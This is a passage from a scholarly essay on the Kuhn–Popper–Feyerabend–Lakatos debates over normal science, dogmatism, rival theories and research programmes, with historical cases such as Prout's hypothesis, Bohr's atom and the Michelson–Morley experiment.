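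Feyerabend also asked where competing theories come from if everyone in a normal period works on the same one. He had agreed with Kuhn in the letters that scientists cannot do research without a paradigm, and concluded that they should always have other paradigms in preparation, so that they could drop a refuted theory and still have something to work with. Kuhn thought that the technical puzzles of normal science usually provide the occasion for a revolution and much of the material for the new theory. He could also point to the few scientists who lose patience early, but if the rivals come from them, the period was not purely normal.

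Feyerabend doubted that purely normal periods had ever existed. Kuhn had treated classical physics, the physics before relativity and quantum theory, as one paradigm, but Feyerabend told him in the letters that it was "a bundle of alternatives". For example, some physicists thought bodies could act on each other at a distance, while others thought they had to be in contact. In the essay, he pointed to three incompatible views that physicists had worked with in the mid-nineteenth century. Kuhn could reply that these views belonged to nearly independent specialties, each with its own paradigm. Feyerabend rejected this in advance, arguing that the interaction between the views brought down classical physics.

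Kuhn said little about such cases in his reply, but he did say that if he were rewriting his book, he would begin with communities of specialists, which may have only about a hundred members. A change can be a revolution for one community and routine for another. The discovery of oxygen transformed chemistry, but to most mathematical astronomers oxygen was just another gas. By this standard, specialists in heat could have been doing normal science while physics as a whole contained several paradigms.

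Chang still finds the reply disappointing, because rivals have competed for long periods even within a single subject. Chang cites five nineteenth-century systems of chemistry and the contest between the particle and wave theories of light. Chemistry is the better example, because the particle theory of light had few defenders for about fifty years after Foucault's experiment of 1850, which looks rather like one of Kuhn's normal periods.

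### The argument over David Bohm

Feyerabend and Kuhn also disagreed about the physicist David Bohm, who in 1952 published an alternative to the standard version of quantum theory, a very successful theory. In Bohm's version, particles always have definite positions and a wave guides their motion, whereas the standard version gives only the probability of finding a particle in a given place. Both versions gave the same predictions for the experiments physicists could do. In his letters, Feyerabend cited Bohm for the view that a theory's limits become clear only after somebody has introduced an alternative and shown that it is preferable.

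In the 1970 volume, Feyerabend reported that Kuhn had criticized Bohm for "disturbing the uniformity of the contemporary quantum theory". Kuhn called this a misrepresentation that he particularly regretted. He shared Bohm's discontent with quantum theory, and had told Feyerabend so, but he thought Bohm's exclusive attention to that discontent was almost certain to fail. He believed nobody was likely to resolve the paradoxes of quantum theory without first connecting them to a concrete technical puzzle in current physics.

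If Kuhn remembered the conversation correctly, he was predicting that Bohm's effort would be wasted, not asking him to conform. But advice like this could discourage work on a rival theory almost as effectively as a rule against it. A theory that makes the same predictions as the accepted one gives physicists no new measurement to explain, so it will seldom meet Kuhn's requirement at the start. Kuhn's own argument about hedging is a reason to want a few people like Bohm, even if each will probably fail.

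### Commitment or dogma

As Schindler reads Kuhn, scientists doing normal science commit themselves to a paradigm because it has explained things that its competitors could not, and each later success gives them more reason to expect that it will solve the next puzzle. They don't drop it over an anomaly, because every theory has some, and a scientist who stopped to examine each one would get little done. Many readers have taken normal science to be dogmatic, with scientists accepting their paradigm uncritically, but Schindler thinks that they have misunderstood Kuhn.

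One of Schindler's examples is the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in the 1960s and found only in 2012, after several failed searches. They kept the theory that predicted it throughout. Schindler asks why they would have gone to such trouble if they were uncritical. The search doesn't prove much by itself, because people who are certain of a theory also look for what it implies, as Le Verrier did with Vulcan. The fact that scientists do eventually change paradigms is better evidence for Schindler.

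Kuhn's 1963 paper has the word "dogma" in its title, which is an obvious problem for this interpretation. Schindler points out that Kuhn applied the word "dogmatism" to normal science only once in the paper. Kuhn associated dogma with a deep commitment to the paradigm and with the expectation that its puzzles have solutions, and he did not say that scientists had to be uncritical. He was much blunter about education, in which students learn a tradition they are "neither invited nor equipped to evaluate".

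Kuhn also came to regret the word "dogma". He did not use it for normal science in his book, and he refused to let anyone reprint the paper. He would take part in the 1965 colloquium only if the organizers changed the title of his session, which went from "Dogma and Revolution in the History of Science" to "Criticism and the Growth of ...".

This shows that Kuhn disliked the word "dogma", but not that he had changed his mind about what it described. In his title he had given dogma a function in research, not only in education. The historian George Reisch, whom Schindler cites, thinks that words such as "commitment" and "rigid" took over its role in the book. Rasner (2025), in *De anomalías y revoluciones científicas*, reads Kuhn's paper as a call for mature sciences to train people to hold firmly to the foundations of their paradigm. And in his opening paper for the 1970 volume, Kuhn associated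 normal science with "abandoning critical discourse". Schindler thinks he wanted to sharpen the contrast with Popper. That is possible, but Kuhn is unlikely to have chosen those words if he did not mean them at all.

Schindler explains convincingly why a community may be right to keep a paradigm, but less convincingly why each member keeps it. Even when a theory has excellent evidence, many of the people who use it can believe it because their teachers did, and Kuhn wrote that students accept theories this way. Schindler expects students to judge for themselves once they have learned enough, but some may never have a reason to.

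Schindler also says that commitment is justified as long as no better alternative is available. Feyerabend would reply that if nobody in a field works on alternatives, none will be available, however poor the accepted theory is.

### Single-minded groups in a plural science

Chang proposes combining the two positions by having several traditions within a science, each of which may concentrate on one paradigm, as Kuhn wanted. Kuhn would have to give up only the claim that every serious scientist in the field should be loyal to the leading paradigm. Chang argues that a group doing normal science needs protection and autonomy but doesn't need to dominate. Its members can take their assumptions for granted and work on their puzzles instead of arguing with other schools.

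Feyerabend's later views also allow for such groups. By the 1970s he wanted different communities to be free to keep their own traditions, and he admired the Chinese government for restoring the standing of traditional medicine alongside Western medicine. Many of these communities believe theirs is the only right way to understand the world. In 1961 Feyerabend could have objected that they were making their theories less testable. By 1975 he no longer believed in a universal scientific method, so he could not insist that every community value testability.

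Chang calls this arrangement tolerant pluralism. Somebody still has to divide money and people among the groups, which Chang thinks a democracy can do imperfectly but reasonably. This may be harder in a small field. If a specialty with a hundred members splits into three, each group has about thirty people to do the detailed work that Kuhn valued. Another reason Kuhn wanted nearly everyone to agree may be that when a whole field expects the same result and doesn't get it, its members cannot easily dismiss the failure as another school's mistake.

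Chang would rather see what he calls interactive pluralism, in which the groups also compete, borrow from one another and sometimes combine their work. This requires scientists to be less single-minded. They may believe that their own approach is the best, but they can't dismiss the others. Chang thinks Feyerabend focused too much on hostile contact between theories, although Feyerabend's account of Galileo shows that supporters of a new theory also have to build on the old one. Feyerabend's example from nineteenth-century physics also needs some kind of contact. If specialists in mechanics and in electricity had left each other alone, nobody would have had to deal with the conflict that led to special relativity.

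## Popper's case for constant criticism with a little dogmatism

Popper thought that scientists should keep looking for weaknesses in a theory however well it is doing, whereas Kuhn wanted them to wait until normal science had run into serious trouble. But Popper also believed science needs some people who defend their theories stubbornly. He makes both points in *Normal Science and its Dangers* (1970), his short reply to Kuhn in the colloquium volume.

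### How normal was normal science?

Popper granted that normal science exists. He admitted he had been only dimly aware of how it differed from revolutionary research, and he thanked Kuhn for pointing this out. But he felt sorry for normal scientists as Kuhn described them. He thought bad teachers had indoctrinated them, so that they could apply a technique without asking why it worked. They reminded him of a conversation in about 1933 with Philipp Frank, who complained that most of his engineering students only wanted to "know the facts". Theories that were not generally accepted made these students uneasy. Popper had seen the same attitude in people trained as scientists, and he warned that it might become normal.

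Popper did not believe that Kuhn's "normal science" had been normal in the past. Charles Darwin was hardly a revolutionary before he published *On the Origin of Species*, but his account of the voyage of the *Beagle* is full of new problems and competing guesses about their solutions. The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann largely followed Maxwell, but he fought the scientific fashion of his day in continental Europe. Popper concluded that there are many gradations between Kuhn's normal scientist and his revolutionary. These examples are weak evidence against Kuhn. He was describing what most scientists do most of the time, and historians write about people like Darwin and Boltzmann because they were unusual.

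Popper had a better counterexample to Kuhn in theories of matter. He thought that Kuhn's pattern of one ruling theory after another fitted astronomy fairly well. But since antiquity, some people have held that matter is continuous, others that it consists of atoms, and others have tried to combine the two ideas. For a time there was also Ernst Mach's view that physics could have no theory of the structure of matter. Popper said that supporters of these theories argued constantly and fruitfully.

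Kuhn could answer that the study of matter was a proto-science for most of this time, since the ancient atomists made no precise predictions. He expected proto-sciences to have competing schools. This answer works less well for the nineteenth century, when chemists could measure the weights of reacting substances accurately and still disagreed about whether atoms existed.

### A role for the dogmatic scientist

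Popper wrote that the dogmatic scientist "has an important role to play", because scientists who give in to criticism too easily will never find out how strong their theories are. He had in mind individuals who defend a theory while others attack it. He distinguished this from the dogmatism he thought Kuhn wanted, in which one dogma dominates a whole field for long periods and hardly anyone attacks it.

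Watkins (1970), in *Against 'Normal Science'*, said that dogmatism about a theory is healthy only as long as other people feel free to criticize and test it. If everyone protected current theories from awkward results, Popper would no longer count those theories as science.

Popper claimed that he had always stressed the need for some dogmatism. Rowbottom (2011), in *Kuhn vs. Popper on Criticism and Dogmatism in Science*, looked for earlier statements and found only two. In a book published in 1963, Popper warned that scientists who accept defeat too easily may never discover that they were very nearly right. The other is a footnote he added to a 1940 article when he reprinted it in the same book. Most of his earlier writing was much less tolerant of dogmatism. In 1934 he said that people who defend classical mechanics until someone conclusively disproves it have the very opposite of a scientific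 attitude. Rowbottom wonders whether Popper added the remark about being nearly right after 1961, when Kuhn gave his paper on dogma in Oxford.

Rowbottom also doubts that Popper needed the word "dogmatism". Duhem's problem gives scientists a good reason not to blame the theory too quickly, whether or not they are committed to it. Popper already let them add an auxiliary assumption instead, but only if it didn't make the whole system less testable. Le Verrier's planet beyond Uranus meets this condition, but Villarceau's undetectable asteroids near Mercury do not. The rule covers only assumptions that somebody has proposed, however, and not how long scientists should keep looking for a good one.

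The philosopher Zuzana Parusnikova objects that Popper gave no objective criterion for the right amount of dogmatism, and so had no way to stop it from spreading. She is right that he gave none, but Watkins's condition does set a limit. It applies to the group rather than to each person, so a scientist can be as stubborn as they like if enough colleagues are still trying to prove them wrong.

### The myth of the framework

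Popper thought Kuhn's case for commitment to a paradigm rested on a logical mistake. As he understood it, Kuhn held that people can discuss something rationally only if they already agree on fundamentals. Popper called this idea the myth of the framework. He accepted that everyone is at any moment a prisoner of their theories, expectations and language, but he thought people could break out at any time if they tried. They would then be in another framework, which should be better and roomier, and they could break out of that too.

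Popper compared frameworks to languages. English and Hopi are completely different, but many Hopi speakers have learned English very well. People with different frameworks do find it hard to talk to each other, but Popper thought Kuhn had exaggerated this difficulty into an impossibility. He thought nothing was more fruitful than discussion between them. His example from physics was the change from Newton's theory of gravity to Einstein's. Einstein's theory implies that Newton's is an excellent approximation, except for bodies with markedly elongated orbits, so physicists can compare the two theories rationally.

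Kuhn replied in *Reflections on my Critics*, his second paper in the volume. Popper had said that scientists need a framework to work in, and Kuhn argued that they cannot both need one and be free to drop it whenever they like. He said they have to live with a framework and explore it before they can break out of it. He also denied having said that people on opposite sides of a revolution cannot understand each other at all. He had called their communication "partial", though he admitted that his book had named this problem without analysing it.

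Popper argues well against the claim that frameworks cannot be compared, but Kuhn's advice doesn't depend on that claim. Kuhn said he opposed constant criticism in mature sciences "exclusively on strategic grounds", not because scientists cannot discuss fundamentals.

Watkins found a different problem in Kuhn's view of frameworks. Kuhn had said that a new paradigm contradicts the old one and is often also incommensurable with it, and Watkins asked how both could be true. Someone who thinks the Bible's account of creation and modern geology are about entirely different things should also think they do not conflict. Ptolemy's and Copernicus's astronomy do conflict, and astronomers could choose between them by looking for a small yearly shift in the positions of nearby stars. The question is just as awkward for Feyerabend, who wanted scientists to invent theories that contradict the accepted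 one and held that some of the best rivals are incommensurable with it.

### Where new paradigms come from

Watkins's main objection was that normal science, as Kuhn described it, could never lead to a revolution. According to Watkins, Kuhn believed that a paradigm has a monopoly on a scientist's thinking, that scientists go straight from one paradigm to the next, and that the two contradict each other. If so, the first person to adopt a new paradigm must invent it and switch to it at the same moment. Kuhn had written that a new paradigm sometimes appears all at once, in the middle of the night, to someone deeply immersed in a crisis. Watkins thought one night was too short for this. Duhem, for example, had traced Newton's idea that gravity weakens with the square of the distance back through Robert Hooke, Kepler and Copernicus to Aristotle. Watkins concluded that, since a serious rival takes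 years to develop, somebody must be thinking heretical thoughts long before the revolution.

This seems right, but it requires only a few dissenters. Most scientists could still be doing normal science at the time, and Kuhn's own argument about hedging gives him a reason to want some who aren't.

Watkins also pointed out that a rival theory can appear without a crisis. Before Newton, Kepler's laws were the leading theory of the solar system. Astronomers knew of one puzzle, that Saturn's motion was disturbed whenever the planet passed Jupiter, but Newton doesn't seem to have thought that Kepler's laws had failed. His theory still contradicted them, and it was better. If astronomers had waited for serious trouble before considering alternatives, they might have waited a long time.

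Margaret Masterman, who did research in computing at the Cambridge Language Research Unit, was the one working scientist in the volume who defended Kuhn. She had also prepared an index of his book. In *The Nature of a Paradigm*, she called the existence of normal science a "crashingly obvious fact" to anyone who has tried to do research. She said that scientists were increasingly reading Kuhn instead of Popper because they recognized their own work in his book. She also accused Watkins of grossly distorting Kuhn's views.

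Masterman counted at least 21 senses of "paradigm" in the book and sorted them into three groups: a view of the world, a set of habits that a community shares, and a concrete device for solving puzzles. Critics had paid attention only to the first. She thought the device mattered most, because a new field often begins with a trick that works, long before anyone has a theory to explain it. Popper told scientists to invent theories and try to refute them, but she thought he could not explain how a new line of research starts. This is a real gap in Popper's account, but it doesn't justify giving up criticism once there is a theory to criticize.

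Masterman disagreed with Kuhn about fields with several paradigms, such as psychology and the social sciences in her day. Kuhn had not separated them clearly enough from fields with no paradigm. Masterman said that researchers in a field with several paradigms can do good normal science within each specialty, but the specialties are narrow, their definitions clash, and the field makes no lasting progress until somebody finds a deeper paradigm. That goes against Feyerabend's pluralism, though she offered it as an observation and gave no detailed cases.

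### What remained in dispute

Kuhn thought his differences with Popper over normal science were only "nuances". He said Popper also saw the need to defend a theory when someone first attacks it, but put more emphasis on deliberately searching for weak points. Kuhn named one genuine disagreement with Popper. He thought that once a field has a good theory, "the time for steady criticism and theory proliferation has passed".

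Mayo (1996), in *Ducks, Rabbits, and Normal Science*, narrows the gap further by describing normal science as a series of severe tests of low-level hypotheses. On this description, Clairaut was testing severely when he checked the calculations of the Moon's orbit, though he was not trying to refute Newton's law of gravity.

Kuhn and Popper would give a single scientist with a puzzling result similar advice, and their differences here can fairly be called "nuances", since both would say not to give up the theory at once. They differ much more on what a whole field should do. In 1850, a few years after astronomers had used Newton's theory to predict Neptune, Kuhn would have wanted nearly all of them to keep applying the theory, while Popper would have wanted them to look for its mistakes.

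### Dividing the roles

Rowbottom thinks Kuhn and Popper both went wrong by asking how one scientist should behave and then recommending the same behaviour to everyone. He proposes that a group divide the work, with some members solving puzzles, some inventing theories, and others attacking theories, defending them or judging the results.

He imagines two dogmatic scientists whose theories cannot both be true. Each refuses to give up their own theory, if necessary blaming one auxiliary assumption after another, and attacks the other's. If everyone were like this, the argument would never end, so the group also needs people to judge it. A third scientist can do this even if they are just as dogmatic about some unrelated theory. Every theory then has a critic, even though nobody in the group has the open mind that Popper recommended.

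Rowbottom gives two reasons for having dogmatic members in a group. They may explore possibilities that a more balanced person would have dropped, and people differ in what they do well. Someone who is good at attacking theories may find working within one boring, and do it badly. Puzzle solving and criticism can also help each other. Puzzle solvers may find problems that the critics can use, and the results of criticism affect which puzzles are worth solving next.

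The idea had precedents. Watkins had said in 1965 that dogmatists need critics around them, and Rowbottom credits Feyerabend with seeing that normal science and criticism should go on at the same time. Rowbottom adds the question of how many people should do each job. He expects the answer to depend on who is available and on the state of the science. For example, if a theory has severe defects and no replacement, more people should be inventing alternatives. In a sequel, *Kuhn vs. Popper on criticism and dogmatism in science, part II*, he illustrates how one might calculate the balance.

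A stubborn scientist is useful to a group only if they cannot silence the others, so the proposal depends on having judges whom neither side controls. Gillies (2023), in *Feyerabend’s Criticisms of Kuhn*, describes how this condition can fail. Suppose the evidence supports three competing theories about equally well, but supporters of one hold the most powerful positions. They could give jobs, grants and journal space only to people who agree with them. After a while the field would look like one of Kuhn's mature sciences, although nobody had won the argument. Governments have done something similar, as when Stalin's made Soviet biologists follow the doctrines of Trofim Lysenko.

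### Rivals as a means of testing

The critics Rowbottom describes could do much of their work by checking a theory's predictions. Feyerabend thought they would also need rival theories, and Popper's own account of testing gives this view some support.

Popper held that a theory is more informative about the world the more possible observations it rules out. To refute a theory, scientists need an observation that it rules out, and they must also accept a simple hypothesis about an effect that others can reproduce. For example, to refute the claim that all swans are white, they would need more than a single report of a black bird. They would also have to accept something like the hypothesis that black swans live in Australia. Tambolo reports that, according to John Preston, Feyerabend saw no reason to stop at such simple hypotheses and thought that complete rival theories would provide the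 most severe tests.

Tambolo agrees with Karim Bschir, who argued in 2015 that Feyerabend's principle of proliferation extends ideas in Popper's first book and is compatible with Popper's philosophy. Watkins's paper supports this reading. He says that Popper's method calls for new theories that contradict existing ones, preferably on points where the existing theories have passed every test so far.

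Feyerabend's view is compatible with Popper's only up to a point. By 1975 Feyerabend was ready to drop his requirement that rivals fit the known facts, and Tambolo thinks Feyerabend gave refuted theories a much larger role in criticism than Popper would have allowed.

Feyerabend also argued, as Popper had not, that a theory becomes more testable when it has rivals. For Popper, testability depends only on the theory itself, so scientists can look for its mistakes without a rival, though they may want one to replace it. In one of the letters to Kuhn, which Bschir quotes, Feyerabend wrote that alternatives are needed because "it is only with their help that it is possible to find anomalies". His usual example was Brownian motion.

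If Feyerabend was right about this, anyone who accepts Popper's demand for the most severe tests should also want scientists to develop rivals to a theory that has not yet failed.

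## Lakatos's case for judging a programme by its record

Popper and Watkins allowed some scientists to defend a theory stubbornly as long as others were free to attack it, but they did not explain how to tell when the defenders had gone on too long. In *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, his long paper for the colloquium volume, Lakatos looked for an answer in how a theory changes under criticism. Scientists can nearly always save a theory from an anomaly, so he asked whether the changes they make also lead to new facts.

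### The hard core and the protective belt

Lakatos judged whole research programmes, because a single theory has no history of changes to look at. Each programme has a hard core of assumptions that its supporters have decided not to give up. In Newton's programme these are the three laws of motion and the law of gravity. A protective belt of auxiliary assumptions surrounds the core, for example about the number of planets or how the atmosphere bends light. When a prediction fails, the supporters leave the core alone and change something in the belt. Lakatos called this rule the negative heuristic.

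Duhem had already shown that logic allows scientists to blame the belt. Lakatos added the condition that they may protect the core as long as their changes to the belt keep producing new predictions that turn out to be right. If the programme stops doing this, they may have to abandon the core as well.

A programme also has a positive heuristic, a partly worked-out plan for improving the belt. Newton began with a single point-like planet moving around a fixed Sun. This contradicted his own third law, under which the planet must also pull on the Sun, so he let both move around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets but ignored their pull on one another. Next he replaced the points with balls, set the balls spinning, and finally let the planets attract each other. According to Lakatos, Newton started to look anxiously at the observations only at this stage. He had made the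 earlier changes because he knew his models were too simple, and he knew roughly what would replace them.

If a scientist already plans to replace a model, its failures are not very surprising. Lakatos therefore thought that scientists with a good plan can list anomalies and put them aside, hoping to explain them later. They need to pay close attention to them only when they have run out of ideas for carrying the plan further. Kuhn's normal scientists also put anomalies aside, but Lakatos's reason for doing so doesn't depend on scientists' training.

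### Progress and degeneration

Lakatos had two tests for progress. Each new version of a programme must predict something the previous version did not, and occasionally one of these new predictions must be confirmed. He did not require confirmation at every step, because a programme may go through a long series of failures before somebody thinks of the right auxiliary assumption. He thought this left enough room for "dogmatic adherence to a programme" when the evidence seems to refute it.

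Lakatos wrote in *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions* (1971) that supporters of a degenerating programme explain discoveries only after others have made them by chance or while working on a rival programme.

Le Verrier's planet beyond Uranus passes both tests. Vulcan passes only the first, because it led to new predictions but nobody confirmed any of them. Lakatos would have called Vulcan ad hoc, since he used the term more broadly than most philosophers, to include changes whose new predictions all fail.

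He also applied it to changes that succeed but have no connection with the programme's plan. Otherwise scientists could make progress too easily, by adding an unrelated prediction, such as the boiling point of a new liquid, to Newton's law of gravity and then confirming it. A more serious case arose in 1900, when the German physicist Max Planck found a formula for the radiation from a hot body that fitted the measurements very well. He regarded it as a lucky guess and set out the same day to find a physical reason for it. Under Popper's rules Planck had no reason to be dissatisfied, since the formula was bold and testable. Lakatos thought Planck was right to be dissatisfied, because the formula did not yet belong to any programme.

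### Prout's whole numbers

Lakatos's most detailed example of a programme that survived its anomalies comes from chemistry. In 1815 the physician William Prout published an anonymous paper claiming that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, if hydrogen counts as one. The idea behind the programme was that all atoms consist of hydrogen atoms. Many measured weights didn't fit, including chlorine's, which is about 35.5.

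In Lakatos's account, Prout's supporters blamed impure samples, so they set out to purify elements better and to overthrow the chemical theories that had made the old methods look reliable. They defeated several such theories, but some fractional weights remained. In 1860 the chemist Jean Stas gave up and declared Prout's idea unfounded. Another chemist, Jean-Charles de Marignac, answered at once that Stas's experiments might be perfectly exact, but that nobody had ruled out a fault in the methods of the time. In 1886 William Crookes suggested that some atomic weights were only averages. He was right, but he combined this idea with a new theory of how to separate elements, which was false and predicted nothing new.

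All of these chemists had assumed that chemical methods can separate any two pure elements. Ernest Rutherford's group gave up this assumption after 1910, realizing that atoms of what chemists had called one element can differ in mass and still behave identically in every reaction. These varieties are now called isotopes. About three quarters of the atoms in ordinary chlorine have a mass of 35 and the rest have a mass of 37, which gives an average near 35.5. Rutherford's colleague Frederick Soddy compared the painstaking measurements of the nineteenth century to finding the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and others more or less empty.

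Lakatos's conclusion that there had never been a rational reason to eliminate Prout's programme seems too strong. By his own tests the programme was doing badly in 1886, when its supporters' newest theory had led to no confirmed predictions. He also admitted that the solution came from a different and distant research programme, and that Prout's followers had never thought of building powerful centrifuges to separate elements. Prout was close to the truth even while his programme had a poor record, but the chemists who stayed with it did not find the solution.

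Lakatos liked to tell history as it would have gone if scientists had been rational by his standards, and to put the deviations in footnotes. In one footnote he says that Prout denied there were any anomalies and gave chlorine a weight of exactly 36. Kuhn protested that no historian would put a statement in a narrative knowing it was false. Schindler, in *Beyond footnotes*, thinks Lakatos has a worse reputation on this subject than he deserves. On Schindler's reading, Lakatos wanted a theory of scientific method to explain as much of history as possible as rational, but didn't expect it to explain everything. Still, if Prout saw no anomalies, he is not an example of someone who knowingly kept a theory in spite of them. Marignac and Crookes are better examples, because they knew about the fractional atomic weights.

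### Competition and shelter

Lakatos agreed with Popper and Feyerabend that a field should have more than one theory. He thought Kuhn's "normal science" was simply a research programme that had achieved a monopoly, and that such monopolies had been rare and brief. He wrote that "the sooner competition starts, the better for progress".

One of his examples was the theory of the atom that the Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed in 1913. In Bohr's theory, electrons circle the nucleus in certain orbits and emit light only when they jump from one orbit to another. According to the accepted theory of electromagnetism, such an atom should collapse, but Bohr developed his theory despite the contradiction. The programme was a great success for about ten years, and then its supporters began to patch it. When their formula for the light from certain molecules failed, they altered one term to fit the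 measurements. In 1924 Alfred Landé accounted for some unexplained pairs of spectral lines with a rule he had made for the purpose. In the same year Louis de Broglie started a rival programme, wave mechanics, which explained Bohr's rules and led to the discovery that a crystal scatters electrons as if they were waves.

Lakatos thought it was a coincidence that wave mechanics appeared just as Bohr's programme was failing, and he wondered what would have happened if de Broglie had published in 1914. Kuhn could answer that by 1914 physicists had produced hardly any of the results on Bohr's atom that wave mechanics later explained. Lakatos partly agreed, saying in a footnote that at least some people should stay with a programme until it seems exhausted, because its rival will then have to account for everything the programme achieved.

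Lakatos thought scientists could eliminate a programme with a poor record only if they also had a rival that explained what the old programme explained and predicted more. This is close to Feyerabend's argument that a troubled theory T should give way to a more promising T′. Lakatos also said that each new fact that supporters of one programme predict becomes an anomaly for its rival, whose supporters can only explain it afterwards. A programme may therefore start to degenerate simply because its rival is doing well.

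This would be hard on new programmes, which usually begin by explaining old facts in a new way and may take decades to predict anything. Lakatos wanted scientists to shelter a young programme from a powerful rival for a while, provided it would count as progressive if the rival did not exist. For example, the theory that heat is the motion of particles lagged for decades behind a theory that did without particles, and overtook it only in 1905, with the explanation of Brownian motion. The rule protects fewer ideas than Feyerabend would have liked. Lakatos sympathized with physicists who are making good progress and have to listen to vague alternatives that lead to no new observations.

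### Why experiments look decisive only later

Lakatos thought scientists call an experiment "crucial" only long afterwards, once one programme has defeated the other, although textbooks often describe such experiments as immediately settling the choice between two theories. His main example was the work of Michelson and Morley.

Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a medium called the ether. Augustin Fresnel held that the Earth moves through an ether at rest, so people on its surface should be able to detect an ether wind. George Stokes thought the Earth drags the nearby ether with it, so there would be no wind at ground level. In 1881 Michelson looked for the wind, found much less than he expected, and announced that Stokes was right. Lorentz then showed that Michelson had miscalculated, because Fresnel's theory predicted only half the effect Michelson had expected.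 Lorentz also found that Stokes's theory contradicted itself. He proposed his own version of the ether theory. Michelson and Morley tested it in 1887 and again found no wind.

Lorentz still did not give up the ether. He suggested that bodies change their dimensions slightly as they move through it, which would prevent Michelson's instrument from detecting the wind. George FitzGerald independently produced a testable version of the same idea, and other experimenters soon refuted that version. In 1897 Michelson looked for a wind higher above the ground. When he found none, he decided that he had drawn the wrong conclusion ten years earlier and that Fresnel had been right.

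When Einstein published special relativity in 1905, physicists had known about the missing ether wind for years without agreeing on what it refuted. A respected 1902 textbook described the ether's existence as almost certain. Einstein's programme explained Michelson's result without an ether and made many other predictions. Physicists came to see the experiment as a refutation of the ether only as this programme succeeded. When Michelson won the Nobel Prize in 1907 for his precision instruments and the measurements he had made with them, neither the presentation speeches nor his own lecture mentioned the ether experiment he is now famous for.

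Mercury's excess motion, too, became a refutation only in hindsight. Lakatos pointed out that an anomaly's effect on a programme depends on how it is eventually explained. If the programme's own supporters explain it, as Le Verrier did with Uranus, it becomes a success for them. If a theory from an unrelated field explains it, such as a better theory of how the atmosphere bends light, the anomaly may disappear. If a rival programme explains it, as Einstein's did with Mercury, it counts against the old one.

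Mercury also caused trouble for Lakatos's definition of progress. He gave credit for predicting new facts, and astronomers had known about Mercury's excess motion long before Einstein explained it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos's student Elie Zahar proposed that a known fact can also count as new for a programme if no rival predicts it and nobody devised the programme's core to explain it. Einstein had developed his theory to solve other problems, so he got the credit for Mercury. Lakatos accepted the change. It looks a little ad hoc, but it is reasonable, because scientists deserve little credit for explaining a fact they designed their theory to fit.

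### Feyerabend's objection about time

If scientists can recognize a decisive experiment only in hindsight, they may not be able to tell in time whether to leave a programme. Feyerabend agreed with much of Lakatos's picture of science but thought this problem made the standards useless in practice.

A programme that seems to be degenerating may be at the beginning of a much longer period of progress. Judging it to be degenerating therefore gives scientists no reason to abandon it, unless Lakatos also says how long they should wait for an improvement. But he designed his standards to avoid a fault he saw in simple versions of falsificationism, which condemn a theory as soon as it fails a test, without giving it time to develop. Any time limit he chose would repeat that fault. Feyerabend asked, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Feyerabend concluded that Lakatos had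 kept permanent standards only as a "verbal ornament", a reminder of happier times when people believed that a few rational rules could govern science.

Prout's programme shows how hard it would be to choose a time limit. A limit of 45 years would have ended it in 1860, when Stas dropped it, and even 90 years would have been too short. But if astronomers had given the search for matter near Mercury as long as Prout's idea needed, they would have continued into the 1950s.

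Lakatos could reply that scientists should judge a programme against its rivals, not by how long it has been in trouble. Astronomers, for example, stopped looking for a planet inside Mercury's orbit because Einstein had a better explanation of Mercury's motion. This reply works well where a strong rival exists, but it gives no guidance in a field without one, where scientists know only that their programme is doing badly. It also helps little when people must decide by a certain date, as some AI alignment researchers believe they must.

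Kuhn made a related complaint, that Lakatos would have told scientists nothing unless he gave them criteria they could use at the time to tell a degenerating programme from a progressive one. This is less fair, because anyone can check whether a programme's recent predictions were new and whether they came true. But scientists cannot infer from these facts how the programme will do in future.

### Appraisal and advice

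Lakatos replied in his 1971 paper that Feyerabend and Kuhn had confused his standards for appraising a programme with firm advice about what to do next. He held that it can be rational to stay with a degenerating programme until a rival overtakes it, "and even after". Scientists who do so are playing a risky game, which is perfectly rational as long as they don't deceive themselves about the risk. They must not deny the programme's poor record, and the rival programmes' scores should always be on public display.

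This reply seems to avoid the problem of the time limit, because nobody has to name a date on which working on a troubled programme stops being rational. A scientist in 1886 could admit that Prout's programme had gone badly for years and still decide to work on it.

Lakatos then said that such people would mostly have to work in private. He thought editors of scientific journals should refuse their papers and research foundations should refuse them money, though he allowed that these decisions might be controversial and would require common sense and some means of appeal. But "should refuse" is advice, even though he addressed it to editors and foundations rather than to the scientists, and it affects what the scientists can do. Someone who needs no equipment and has a salary from another job may be able to continue in private, but a chemist who needs a laboratory usually can't.

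The advice to editors is easier to defend than the advice to foundations. Lakatos expected papers from a degenerating programme to consist mainly of solemn restatements of its position and ad hoc answers to its difficulties. An editor can reject a paper for those faults without judging the whole programme, and can still accept a later paper that reports a successful new prediction. A foundation has to decide before anyone has done the work. If it refuses every proposal from a programme with a poor record, it may prevent the experiment that would have improved the record.

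Lakatos himself wrote, in an appendix to his 1970 paper, that a brilliant group of scholars, with a rich society to pay for a few well-planned tests, might push almost any programme ahead. If so, a programme's record depends partly on how much talent and money it has received, and a foundation that stops funding a programme because of its bad record makes the record more likely to stay bad.

In 1974 Lakatos's student Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, made one of the first attempts to apply the method to a live dispute. He compared two programmes that tried to explain why groups differ in their average scores on intelligence tests, and concluded that the environmental programme was degenerating compared with the hereditary one. Thirteen years later James Flynn published evidence of large differences in scores between generations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental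 programme took the lead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos's method allows for such reversals, though this one was embarrassing. Urbach's conclusion would have done harm if foundations had followed the 1971 advice and stopped paying for research into environmental causes.

Feyerabend replied in *Against Method* that Lakatos has to choose whether anyone must act on his standards. If foundations and scientists must, they will end some programmes that would have recovered, which is the mistake Lakatos accused Popper of making. If nobody must, the standards are hardly different from "anything goes". The encyclopedia compares such standards to a state whose police may call people criminals but can never arrest anyone. Feyerabend dedicated the book to Lakatos as a "fellow-anarchist". Lakatos had planned to write a reply, but he died in 1974, the year before the book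 came out. He may not have had an answer, since he had been reading drafts of the argument for the last six years of his life, and his surviving letters to Feyerabend contain plenty of cheerful threats but no counterargument.

The comparison with the police is a little unfair to Lakatos. An honest public record is much weaker than a rule for eliminating programmes, but it can still influence people who are free to ignore it, as a restaurant review does. Students choosing a field would learn which programmes had predicted something recently, and supporters of the others would have to explain why they expected better results in future.

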